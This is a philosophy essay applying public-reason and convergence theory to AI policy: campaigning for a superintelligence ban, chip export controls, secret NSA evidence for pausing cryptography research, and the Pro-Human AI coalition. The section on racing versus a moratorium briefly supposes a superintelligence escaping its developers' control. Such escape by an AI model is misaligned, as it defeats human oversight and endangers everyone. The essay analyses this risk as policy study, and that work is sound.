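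Beth's dishonesty does not settle whether the ban is justified to Joe. If her real estimate is wrong and *q* is 50%, he may have sufficient reason to accept the ban. But his support is poor evidence that he has such a reason. Convergence theorists ask what Joe would accept if adequately informed, and he might then rely on a much lower figure than the one Beth gave him.

Clara also puts *q* at 5%, and she tells Joe so. She explains that she supports the ban because she fears extinction, and that some economists expect many more job losses than she does. She invites him to read both sides and judge for himself. *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* discusses a principle proposed by Brian Carey that would permit this. Carey requires a speaker to declare whether she believes that the reason she offers is a public reason sufficient to justify the proposal. He thinks it can be respectful to offer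 an argument one doubts, since anyone may be mistaken. A utilitarian professor does this when she gives her students the best case for rival theories.

*Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* replies that a speaker who encourages someone to accept something she thinks is false, in order to win his vote, manipulates him and uses him as a means, even if she admits what she is doing. Political argument also differs from a seminar because it can produce a law that affects everyone. The paper adds that well-informed elites could exploit the freedom to use arguments they don't believe, which is a fair worry when an AI researcher is talking to someone who has never read an economic forecast.

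However, the paper's argument covers only public officials. It compares an official to a member of a worker-owned grocery who spends the shop's money on her favourite ice cream and so owes her fellow owners an explanation they can assess. Clara holds no public power in trust. She also isn't encouraging Joe to believe the higher forecasts, since she has told him she doubts them.

Quong's principle may still forbid what Clara does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the principle seems to rule out *reasoning from conjecture*, in which someone argues from another person's beliefs while both know that she does not share them. Micah Schwartzman has defended this kind of reasoning against the charge of insincerity. If Quong's principle forbids it, an atheist may not openly tell a believer what she thinks his scripture implies about AI, which seems too strict. Clara treats Joe as someone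 who can make up his own mind, provided she doesn't show him only the gloomy forecasts.

### Making workers worse off

Rules about sincerity govern what campaigners tell Joe about *q*, but campaigners could also change his mind by raising *L*. Suppose Congress is considering a wage insurance scheme that would cut Joe's loss from $40,000 to $8,000. With the scheme, his expected loss would be only $4,000 even if *q* is 50%, and he would prefer no ban. If Anna's allies persuade Congress to reject the scheme, his expected loss would be $20,000 and he would have a reason to support the ban.

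Anna could then truthfully tell Joe that his job is at risk and that a ban would protect him. She would meet all of Quong's conditions. Joe's reason would also count under the convergence test, which disregards how people's circumstances came about. But her side would have helped create Joe's need for protection by taking away an option he might have preferred to the ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred grant that their strategy is "at the very least, ethically dubious". They defend it as better than exploiting accidents, which they consider closer to terrorism. They argue that automation is normally a permissible way of harming people, partly because it promises to benefit almost everyone in the long run.

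This defence suits an employer better than a campaigner. An employer who replaces Joe with a machine can say that automation will also make Joe's children richer. A campaigner who speeds up automation to provoke a ban intends to stop that process, so she can claim only the gains that have already arrived.

Sterri and Skjelbred also see that workers will not trust people who did nothing to prevent automation. They suggest that the strategy would need one group to hasten automation while another built a coalition with labour organisations. The plan would fall apart if the public found out, and they leave open whether anyone could coordinate it in secret. A coalition builder who knew about the first group would have to conceal it from the unions, and Carey's definition of manipulation includes withholding information that might change someone's conclusion. A coalition builder who did not know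 would be sincere, but Sterri and Skjelbred ask readers to think of the AI safety community as something close to a single agent, and on that view her ignorance would not excuse the community.

Campaigners could avoid the deception by supporting protections for workers now and arguing openly for a ban if mass unemployment came anyway. This would reduce the anger that the plan relies on.

### Restrictions that workers sought themselves

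Workers have also demanded limits on AI without anyone recruiting them. In 2023 the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike and won a contract that required Hollywood studios to get performers' consent for digital replicas (computer-made copies of a person's face, body or voice) and to pay for using them. That year California's legislature also passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained human in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

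Sincerity is much less of a problem in these cases, because the people making the argument stood to lose and wanted the rule for its own sake. But a sincere demand may still fail the convergence test. The actors' contract largely avoids the test, because the studios agreed to it and the state did not impose it. The truck rule is coercive, so the state would have to justify it to everyone subject to it. Road safety is a reason they all share, but a haulier who has studied the accident figures might conclude that software drives more safely than a tired human, and prefer no rule.

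Joe's reason for wanting a human-driver rule does not obviously give him a reason to want a ban on superintelligence. Software can drive a truck without exceeding human ability at most tasks, so the ban might not save his job. The human-driver rule would protect his job whatever anyone built, as long as the state enforced it. Once he had that protection, *q* might fall so far that the ban's benefits to him no longer outweighed its drawbacks.

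The actors' demand is even further from a ban. A performer who can license her replica may earn more as the technology improves, so she has a reason to want better AI on her own terms. McCoy (2026), in *The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms*, asks whether workers and communities can take control of technology and direct it to socially useful goals. Someone who wants that does not have to want research to stop. The construction unions oppose even a halt to building data centres.

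Sterri and Skjelbred give the best argument for connecting the two kinds of rule. They expect any ban on *using* AI to be temporary, because investors could keep funding research while looking for ways round the ban or turning the public against it. As the systems improved, using them would become more tempting, and once the ban fell, workers would lose their jobs all at once. Joe's rule might therefore last longer if the state also limited research. Unions have a further reason to worry about very capable AI, because a strike works only while an employer needs the strikers. If studios could make popular films without actors, the actors would have little to bargain with.

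These arguments give workers a reason to oppose any AI that could do most people's jobs, even if it is perfectly safe. They give no reason to oppose a dangerous system that a company keeps in its laboratory and never puts to work, though a safety advocate might worry most about that system. Joe still has a reason to oppose it, because it might kill him, and all three campaigners could sincerely offer him that reason.

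## Chip controls and secret evidence: security reasons for restricting AI

Security reasons for restricting AI can be harder to check than forecasts about jobs. A truck driver who doubts a forecast about his job can look up others, but governments keep some of the security evidence secret. The reasons for American controls on exporting AI chips are easier to check, because the government has given them in public.

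### What the November rule forbids

The United States has been tightening its controls on exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could get round these controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department tried to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to computing power for companies based in Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, and for foreign subsidiaries of all these companies. The threshold is roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, in one data centre or several linked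 ones. Data centres that were already providing that much have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences now, because American officials fear that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Anyone who wilfully breaks American export law can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department issued the rule without first asking for public comments. People may comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

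### Supporters and opponents

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule partly because it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that tighter chip controls have support in both parties.

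China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that restricting chips and hardware will not by itself stop China from developing advanced AI.

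American chipmakers have opposed a related bill, the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track where their chips go. Their trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could track its chips. If Foster's account is right, an Nvidia executive could not use infeasibility as a defeater, because the executive doesn't believe tracking is infeasible. The executive might still have a defeater based on cost.

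Informed people also disagree about chip controls because they disagree about the future of AI. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its controls on direct sales to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it began to consider licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, has called loosening the controls "nuts". Brookings is more sympathetic to loosening, but it cites an article in which Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that many decisions about chip controls depend largely on how soon one expects superintelligence. If it is two years away, chips withheld today could decide who builds it, but if progress levels off, the controls may mostly cost American companies sales and encourage China to make its own chips. A citizen who has studied the evidence and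 expects a plateau could therefore prefer to have no controls.

### Winning the race or stopping it

Moolenaar wants to restrict chips so that the United States can win the AI race, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants to restrict them to prevent such a race. Sanders's office defends the export ban in his data centre bill on those grounds, but the ban could apply even to allies, so it is a different rule from the November one. Still, someone who shared Sanders's aims could accept the November rule as a first step, because it might leave fewer laboratories able to build a superintelligence. Steve Bannon, who signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, also wants to cut China off from chips.

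A government could impose no export controls (N), export controls alone (E), or export controls with a pause at home (P). A citizen who wants to win the AI race might rank these E, N, P, while one who wants everybody to slow down might rank them P, E, N. Both prefer E to N, so neither has a defeater for export controls. On the convergence view, it doesn't matter that one hopes the controls will help American companies reach superintelligence first and the other hopes that nobody will reach it.

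Their disagreement would return when officials applied the rule, because a licence requirement lets officials decide which sales to allow. The first citizen would want them to approve a sale that earned money for American companies and helped China only a little, while the second would want them to refuse nearly all sales. Over several years, officials could put either citizen's preferred policy into effect without changing the rule's text.

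The rest of the November rule suits the first citizen better. It removes most of a January 2025 regulation that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some AI models. When it announced the rule, the Commerce Department's export bureau also promised to promote the use of American technology around the world (BIS 2026). The threshold of about 760 chips is nearly 50 times the cluster size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. If the second citizen concluded that the controls were making China race harder and reducing its willingness to sign a treaty, she would rank N above E and would then have a defeater.

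The rule also applies to people who have no say in American politics. Suppose a Malaysian woman owns a data centre and wants to rent computing power to a Chinese company. The American government is threatening her with penalties for a deal between two foreign businesses. The Chinese company loses an opportunity, but the rule coerces her, so on the convergence view she has the stronger claim to a justification. American officials could answer that she bought American chips and must accept the conditions of sale. That answer is fair for chips she buys from now on, but weaker for chips she bought before the rule existed.

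### Why the same fear can favour a pause or oppose it

The two citizens may agree about the danger and still disagree about a pause at home. Suppose both believe that a superintelligence would give whoever controlled it overwhelming military power. One concludes that the United States must not stop while China continues. VTDigger (2026) reports that critics in both parties make this argument against halting data centre construction, saying that a halt would disarm the country. The other doubts that anyone would control a superintelligence. She thinks an American system that escaped its developers would threaten Americans as much as a Chinese one would, and that hurrying makes an escape more likely.

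Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues develop the second citizen's argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) and summarise the paper in an essay, *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven). They argue that a government that cares only about its own country can prefer a moratorium if losing control of a superintelligence would do the country enough harm. Unlike a missile, which mainly harms the enemy, an uncontrolled superintelligence also threatens the country that built it. Critics of a moratorium usually treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be better off stopping but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues reply that this assumes losing control would harm a country less than winning would benefit it.

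A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A safe American win is worth 1 to the United States, a safe Chinese win −1, and a pause by both countries 0. If either country races, there is a 10% chance that somebody loses control, an outcome worth −*c* to the United States. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives the average result for the United States when *c* is 2 and when it is 20.

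| Cost of losing control | American choice | If China pauses | If China races |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 2 | Race | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| *c* = 2 | Pause | 0 | −1.1 |
| *c* = 20 | Race | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| *c* = 20 | Pause | 0 | −2.9 |

When *c* is 2, racing is better whatever China does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 20, the United States should pause if China does, because racing alone would give it 0.9 − 0.1*c*, which is negative once *c* is more than 9. If China races, the United States should still race, unless competition makes developers careless. If the risk doubled to 20% when both countries raced, racing would give the United States −4.0, which is worse than pausing alone.

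This kind of argument suits the convergence view because it starts from what the security hawk already cares about. It gives him a reason to support a moratorium for his own country's sake, without appealing to future generations or the welfare of the Chinese. It is strongest for a moratorium that both countries observe and can verify. He could accept the whole argument and still have a defeater for an American pause if he expected China to continue and did not think competition added much risk.

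He could also put *c* below 9. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' spending and rhetoric suggest they still expect to gain more than they risk. They answer the common comparison with the Manhattan Project by pointing out that its scientists understood how their bomb would work and could test it, while nobody can reliably predict how a superintelligence would behave. That gives him a reason to reconsider the risk, but it doesn't determine what number he should use.

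### Restrictions with secret grounds

Everyone in that argument can read the same evidence, but intelligence agencies, which are becoming involved in regulating AI, often rely on evidence that the public can't see. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed requiring developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), America's main code-breaking agency, access to their most capable models at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) reports that a developer who refused could be fined at least $100,000 a day. Under the proposal, the NSA could offer guidance but could not block a release. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary version of the same testing.

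A citizen can judge the case for Warner's bill without a security clearance. *A Framework for America's AI Future*, from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, argues that some models can already find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, faster than people can. She can check that claim against published reports. The reason for testing would be public even if the results of each test stayed secret. The bill is less satisfactory for developers, because it does not explain how they could take part in a classified review or dispute its findings.

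The government seems to have gone further than Warner proposes, and with less explanation. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that its reasons for keeping this quiet are not entirely clear. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. According to VandeHei, the companies had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on work that might eventually help break encryption, though they had not broken it. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research. The discussions had stayed secret since the summer, and it is unclear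 whether every company agreed to pause.

A government does not owe a company public justification for a request the company can safely refuse, because a request is not a coercive rule. But refusing may not feel safe if the same government can hold back the company's next model. Suppose the government instead made the pause compulsory and kept its evidence secret. Could a citizen have sufficient reason to accept the pause?

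Secret evidence raises a different problem from religious reasons. An atheist can read his neighbour's scripture and still give it no authority, but he would give the NSA's evidence a good deal of authority if he could read it. A fully idealised version of him would know what the agency knows, so the evidence would count among his reasons. But Gaus and Vallier idealise citizens only moderately, and an ordinary citizen can't learn what is in a classified file by reasoning well. On their version of the test, the evidence itself gives him no reason, so he needs some other reason to believe that the restriction is warranted.

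### Trusting people who have seen the evidence

One possible reason is that someone he trusts has checked the evidence. A panel of judges, legislators or scientists with security clearances could examine it and report whether it supports the restriction. People often rely on experts this way, as when they cross a bridge without seeing the engineer's calculations.

How much the panel's approval should persuade him depends on how often it refuses. Suppose that before hearing from the panel he thinks there is a 30% chance that a secret restriction is warranted. If the panel approves 95% of warranted restrictions and only 10% of unwarranted ones, its approval should raise his estimate to

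(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 80%.

If the panel also approves 90% of the unwarranted ones, his estimate should rise only to about 31%, because approval from a panel that hardly ever refuses is weak evidence.

From 2006, a secret US court repeatedly allowed the NSA to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. A citizen who remembers this can reasonably give less weight to the word of another secret panel. Moderate idealisation would not remove her doubts, and might strengthen them by restoring details she had forgotten.

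An independent panel would also be hard to staff. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and people to test the best models thoroughly, so a panel might have to rely on the agency it was meant to check. The developers also have the relevant knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though they say there is no immediate threat. Their statement is somewhat credible because companies don't usually welcome being told to stop, but they may also like the publicity about how capable their models are.

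### Promising to publish later

A government could instead promise to publish its evidence once that was safe. For cryptography, that could be when banks, hospitals and agencies have moved to newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say that the weaknesses do not affect those standards, so publication should then do much less harm. The NSA has already issued a public warning and guidance on how to switch.

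If a government promises to publish its secret evidence in 2030, that evidence gives citizens no reason to accept a restriction that coerces them in 2026. The promise helps indirectly, because officials who expect the public to read their evidence have a motive not to exaggerate it, which gives citizens more reason to trust them in the meantime. The promise is more credible if the restriction expires unless the government publishes the evidence by a fixed date.

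Even if a promise to disclose the evidence is kept, the disclosure may come too late. If a restriction delayed a medical model, a patient who needed it might die before learning that the evidence for the restriction was poor. Some evidence may never be safe to publish, such as a report from a spy who still lives in the country she spied on. Warner's bill would create a public register of models and a public database of AI incidents. These would help citizens see what developers were doing, but citizens still wouldn't learn from them why the NSA had objected to a particular model.

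### Refusing to count what citizens cannot see

A stricter convergence theorist could refuse to count secret evidence and require the state to justify every restriction using only what the public can know. Otherwise a government could defend almost any restriction by claiming to have seen something alarming, and no citizen could show that it was wrong.

The obvious objection is that the secret evidence may be true and urgent. If publishing a weakness would let criminals use it, a government that had to publish before acting would have to either cause harm by publishing or allow harm by not acting. Nearly everybody wants protection from attack, and so has reason to want a government that can avoid that choice.

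The strict view can allow restrictions based on secret evidence if citizens openly accept a rule for such decisions in advance. The rule might let officials use classified evidence to pause a narrow line of research for 90 days if an independent panel agreed, and require them to give public reasons for any extension. Each citizen could compare this rule with having none, without seeing the evidence. The programmer who thinks the state should not supervise people's computers might still reject it, but many people who distrust the NSA could accept a power that expires so soon.

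None of this helps to justify the administration's treatment of the rejected models, because citizens have neither the evidence nor a public rule for officials' decisions. The cryptography pause is easier to defend now than it was in the summer. Since OpenAI and Anthropic published their statement, a citizen can support a short compulsory pause without understanding the mathematics, because she knows that the weaknesses exist and that replacing the old encryption takes time. She cannot yet judge whether the pause should last three months or five years, so a five-year pause would need evidence that the government has not published.

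## The Pro-Human AI coalition: will agreement without shared reasons last?

A pause meant to last for years needs supporters who will stay that long. People who back a restriction for different reasons may split once it starts to disadvantage one of them, and anyone who expects the others to leave has less reason to commit now. The American coalition that calls itself "pro-human" is a good case to study because trade unions, churches and family-policy groups have joined researchers who fear human extinction.

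### Thirty-three principles

The coalition published its founding text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on 4 March. By early December, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed it. According to a Future of Life Institute press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), members wrote the declaration in a series of workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans.

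The 33 principles come under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the responsibility of AI companies. Legislators could turn some of them into law with little rewriting. For example, companies would have to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties. Others, such as the principle that everyone should share broadly in AI's benefits, leave nearly all the details unsettled. One principle repeats the 2025 statement's demand for a prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word.

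The labour signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation. The religious signatories include Johnnie Moore, who signed for the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. The AI researchers who signed include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Another signatory, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family.

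The AFL-CIO Tech Institute calls work "an essential element of human dignity" in its own attached statement. It also maintains that AI does not supersede the knowledge and hands-on work that many jobs require. A researcher who signed because he expects AI to outdo people at everything believes nearly the opposite. These signatories disagree about the facts as well as what matters.

The drafters sometimes found wording that suits both sides of a disagreement. They wrote that AI systems must not receive legal personhood, and added that nobody should design systems "such that they deserve personhood". A believer who thinks only God can create a person doesn't need the second clause, but someone who thinks a future machine might deserve personhood would be unlikely to sign without it.

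Signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* does not commit signatories to very much. In the Future of Life Institute's January 2026 text, they "agree with the spirit" of the principles, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute used similar words. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, also signed, so evidently signatories do not have to stop building AI.

### The assembly in Washington

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought several hundred people to Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly. Senator Bernie Sanders told them that "when you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes", as Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes*. He warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. He wanted President Trump to use his summit with Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty under which both countries would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

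Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House, also wanted to slow AI down, but thought Congress would take too long to pass a law. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said. He also wanted the United States to cut China off from American-made chips.

These proposals may conflict. China might be less willing to sign a treaty with a government that had just cut off its chip supply, though Bannon could answer that the cutoff would give Trump something to trade. An executive order is also generally easier to undo than a treaty, because a president can revoke it without anyone's approval. Leaving a treaty usually takes longer, although the United States left the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences in 2002 after only six months' notice. Both men needed Trump to act, but CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026) reports that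 he wanted to speed AI up.

Other speakers had other priorities. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, who wanted politicians to make safety "as important as innovation". She cited as a model an agreement in which Microsoft promised teachers' unions not to train AI on students' data. Such an agreement restricts a company far less than a pause would.

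Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children. She told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Anyone in a broad coalition has to consider such offers, because opponents can try to break it up by giving one member what she wants.

### From the assembly to the elections

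Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar released the text of their bill to ban superintelligence. The bill relies on Congress, which Bannon thought too slow. But The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers* reports that he also joined progressives in wanting restrictions on data centres, setting aside their disagreements over issues such as immigration because he considers AI the "defining issue" of the future.

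Super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million in the November elections, by Gage's count. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on a campaign but may not coordinate with the candidate.) Groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million, and groups backed by technology investors and executives spent $27.9 million. Two of the groups that wanted stricter rules, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, together campaigned against 11 candidates, all of whom lost.

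That is an impressive record, but the groups chose their own targets and may have picked candidates who were already in trouble. The record also doesn't show what the winners' supporters would agree to, since a voter could help defeat a candidate friendly to the AI companies without having any view on a treaty with China. Gage's guide also treats the AI safety movement, the left-leaning AI populists and the MAGA populists as separate factions, although people from all three had shared the stage in September.

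### The assurance problem

Sanders, Bannon and the unions would each find it easier to keep supporting a restriction if they knew the others would too. Philosophers call this the assurance problem, and Zhang (2018), in *Public reason secularism*, traces it to Hobbes. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, people with an assurance problem would rather keep an agreement, provided that enough others do.

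Suppose that two fictional senators, Dana and Ed, have promised to support a pause on advanced AI for five years. Dana wants to protect workers, and Ed wants to keep dangerous technology from the country's enemies. A company then offers to build a laboratory in Dana's state if she helps to end the pause. If she refuses and Ed keeps his promise, the pause lasts and she is better off by 4, in whatever units she measures such things. If she refuses and Ed gives in to an offer of his own, she has turned away the jobs for nothing and is worse off by 6. Giving in herself counts as 0. If *p* is the chance that Ed keeps his promise, she should keep hers only if

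4*p* > 6(1 − *p*),

that is, if *p* is above 60%. If she thinks the odds are even, she will abandon the pause. Ed may reason in the same way about her, and the pause may then collapse although both of them wanted it to last.

Rawls worried about this problem for a society's whole conception of justice, not just for a single law. The philosopher Paul Weithman reads him as relying on public reason to solve it. Acting justly sometimes requires people to give up a good deal by the standards of their own religion or philosophy. According to Zhang, Weithman thinks it is rational for someone to make that sacrifice only when she is confident that enough others will do the same. When officials defend their decisions with shared political values, each shows the rest that she accepts those values as authoritative, even where her own doctrine might favor a different decision.

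In the senators' case, Ed could defend the pause by saying that people have an equal claim to protection from catastrophe. Dana accepts that claim too, so she can judge for herself how strong it is and whether a change in circumstances would weaken it. If he relied instead on a theory of national destiny that meant nothing to her, she would find it hard to predict what he would do next year. Zhang adds that citizens who keep looking for reasons that hold for all of them together, not just for one person or another, gradually become more cooperative.

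### Kogelmann and Stich on costly signals

But an unreliable partner can use the same words as a reliable one. Kogelmann and Stich (2016), in *When Public Reason Fails Us*, argue that people can invoke public reasons too easily for such talk to assure anyone. They add that listeners often can't tell whether a remark expresses a public reason, and that the requirements of public reason conflict with the diversity Rawls wanted to accommodate.

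Kogelmann and Stich think officials would do better to engage in *convergence discourse*, which draws on people's deepest convictions instead of only their shared values. To reassure a Catholic colleague, an atheist official would explain how Catholic teaching supports the principles they both live under. She would first have to learn a good deal of Catholic teaching, and someone who planned to defect next year would probably not take the trouble. Zhang says convergence theorists expect people to make this effort to assure one another. Kogelmann and Stich's subtitle compares it to a blood oath, in which people cut themselves to prove that they mean what they promise.

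Arguing from one's deepest convictions can be risky in another way. A pastor who tells his congregation that God requires a pause will be embarrassed to change sides if a donor asks him to, and he may lose secular allies by making the argument in religious terms. He would run neither risk if he made only a bland remark about serving humanity.

A signal like this works when sending it is worth the effort for committed senators but not for opportunists. Suppose that half the senators in Ed's position are committed to the pause and half are opportunists. On an invented scale, Dana's trust is worth 10 to a committed senator, who wants years of cooperation, but only 4 to an opportunist, who expects to leave soon. Learning Dana's outlook well enough to argue from it takes either of them effort equal to 6 on the same scale, so only the committed senator will do it.

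But some opportunists may have voters who admire a senator for reaching out to the other side. If that admiration is worth 3, the signal costs such a senator only 3 overall, and he will send it too. When 40% of opportunists have voters like these, the chance that a senator who sends the signal is committed falls to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 71%.

| What Dana observes | Who does it | Chance that Ed is committed | Should she keep her promise? |
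|---|---|---|---|
| Ed praises the pause in shared terms, which costs nothing | Everyone | 50% | No |
| Ed argues from her outlook, and no opportunist's voters reward it | Committed senators only | 100% | Yes |
| The same, but 40% of opportunists' voters reward it | Committed senators and some opportunists | 71% | Yes |
| The same, but 80% of opportunists' voters reward it | Committed senators and most opportunists | 56% | No |

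The last two rows illustrate an objection from *Convergence's Democracy Problem* (2018), a critique of Kogelmann and Stich. The objection is that because constituents influence their representatives, nobody can tell how much the sender gives up by sending the signal, so it can't provide assurance. In the example, Dana can still rely on the signal if she knows that fewer than two thirds of opportunists have such voters. If she doesn't know the proportion, she is not much better off than if Ed had only praised the pause.

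Kogelmann and Stich also conclude that a more diverse society is better at solving the assurance problem. The example supports them up to a point. If Ed and Dana had almost the same outlook, learning hers might reduce his payoff by only 1, and any opportunist would do it. But if their outlooks were so different that learning hers reduced his payoff by 12, even a committed senator would not think it worthwhile, and Dana would learn nothing. Zhang makes a related complaint about scale. A family that can't choose between Italy and Norway for its holiday can talk until they all understand each other's wishes, but a country of strangers can't study every outlook its members hold, especially as new ones keep arriving.

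*The Well-Ordered Society under Crisis* formally compares the two remedies in a just society where enough people have stopped complying to threaten its stability. In this analysis, public reason fails completely to restore order, while convergence discourse does better but has critical limitations. So Kogelmann and Stich seem to be right that shared reasons alone give little assurance, even if their own remedy is less dependable than they hoped.

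### Evidence from the coalition

Signing the Declaration carried about as little political risk as praising the pause in shared terms. Appearing at the assembly may have carried more. Two days later, the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and the union leaders of joining hands with "the fascist right" because they had shared a platform with Bannon and with Amy Kremer, who organised the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021. Bannon was also opposing a president he used to work for.

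It is hard to say how much any of this hurt the speakers. The World Socialist Web Site is a Trotskyist publication that has long opposed Sanders, so he probably lost few supporters over its article. Curi reports that some speakers hoped to use public anxiety about AI to win over undecided voters in the midterms. For them the event may have been an opportunity rather than a sacrifice. This is the uncertainty that the critique of Kogelmann and Stich describes.

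Sharing a platform does not amount to convergence discourse either. Sanders talked about lost jobs. Bannon told Curi that "the Oligarchs" had lied about the dangers of AI. Each gave reasons that his own followers already accepted, and neither needed to learn much about the other side's reasons. Toscano came a little closer when he defended the principles as good for the American worker as well as for the family, but a conservative can make that argument without learning much about the other side.

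Rawlsians can't claim the coalition as evidence for their side, because even if its members stay together for ten years, either theory could explain it. The Declaration's preamble appeals to values that most citizens share, including national security, civil liberties and democratic government. But from the beginning, members have also given their own reasons, sometimes in separate statements.

Nothing has yet tested the coalition members' commitment. Congress has enacted neither a pause nor a ban, so no member has had to keep supporting one against her own interests. People can easily agree for nine months on a demand that requires little sacrifice. We would learn much more if Congress offered the unions strong job protections on condition that they dropped their demand for a prohibition on superintelligence. If the unions refused, the researchers would have good evidence of the unions'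 commitment, whatever reasons they gave for refusing.

Convergence theorists might also question how much it matters whether the coalition lasts, since they think a rule should lapse once someone loses her reason to accept it. If the unions left because Congress had found another way to protect jobs, they wouldn't have betrayed anyone. People need assurance that their partners won't leave for a better offer while they still have sufficient reason to stay, though the two kinds of departure can look the same from outside.

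### Weithman's objection about political autonomy

Even a coalition that lasted for decades might not satisfy Weithman. In *Convergence and Political Autonomy* (2011), he objects that convergence leaves out a valuable part of democracy, in which citizens govern themselves together. People on a bus may all have good reasons for being there, but they are not travelling together as a group of friends would be. Similarly, citizens who accept a law for unrelated reasons each live under a law that suits them, but they have not made it as a body. If a child asked why her country had a pause on AI, Dana and Ed could each explain why they supported it, but they could not give her a reason that belonged to the country as a whole.

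Neufeld (2019) develops this kind of objection in more detail in *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy*. He starts from Rawls's description of citizens who "as a corporate body impose rules on one another", and explains it with an amended version of Michael Bratman's theory of shared intentions. On Bratman's theory, roughly, two people paint a house together when each intends that they paint it together, their plans fit together, and both know all this. Neufeld calls citizens who govern themselves in a comparable way a *civic people*. He argues that they can achieve full political autonomy but citizens under the convergence view cannot.

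A convergence theorist can reply that Bratman's own theory allows people to share an intention for different reasons. Two people can paint a house together even if one dislikes its colour and the other wants to get rid of the mildew. Dana and Ed likewise both intend the country to keep the pause, and they work together to keep it.

The comparison supports convergence less well once something unexpected happens. The painters will eventually finish, but citizens must keep interpreting and amending a law for as long as they keep it. Suppose a hospital asks for an exemption from the pause to train a model that would replace most of its nurses. Ed sees no threat to the country's security and says yes, while Dana says no. A shared plan like the painters' doesn't help Ed and Dana settle this question, but a shared reason might.

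The stronger reply is that the consensus view, unlike convergence, lets a majority impose a law on a citizen who has no sufficient reason of her own to accept it. It seems odd to say that she governs herself more fully that way. Weithman and Neufeld can answer that political autonomy belongs to citizens acting as a body, and that she takes part in it even when she loses the vote. But the law is enforced against her as an individual, and it is not clear that taking part in collective autonomy should console her much.

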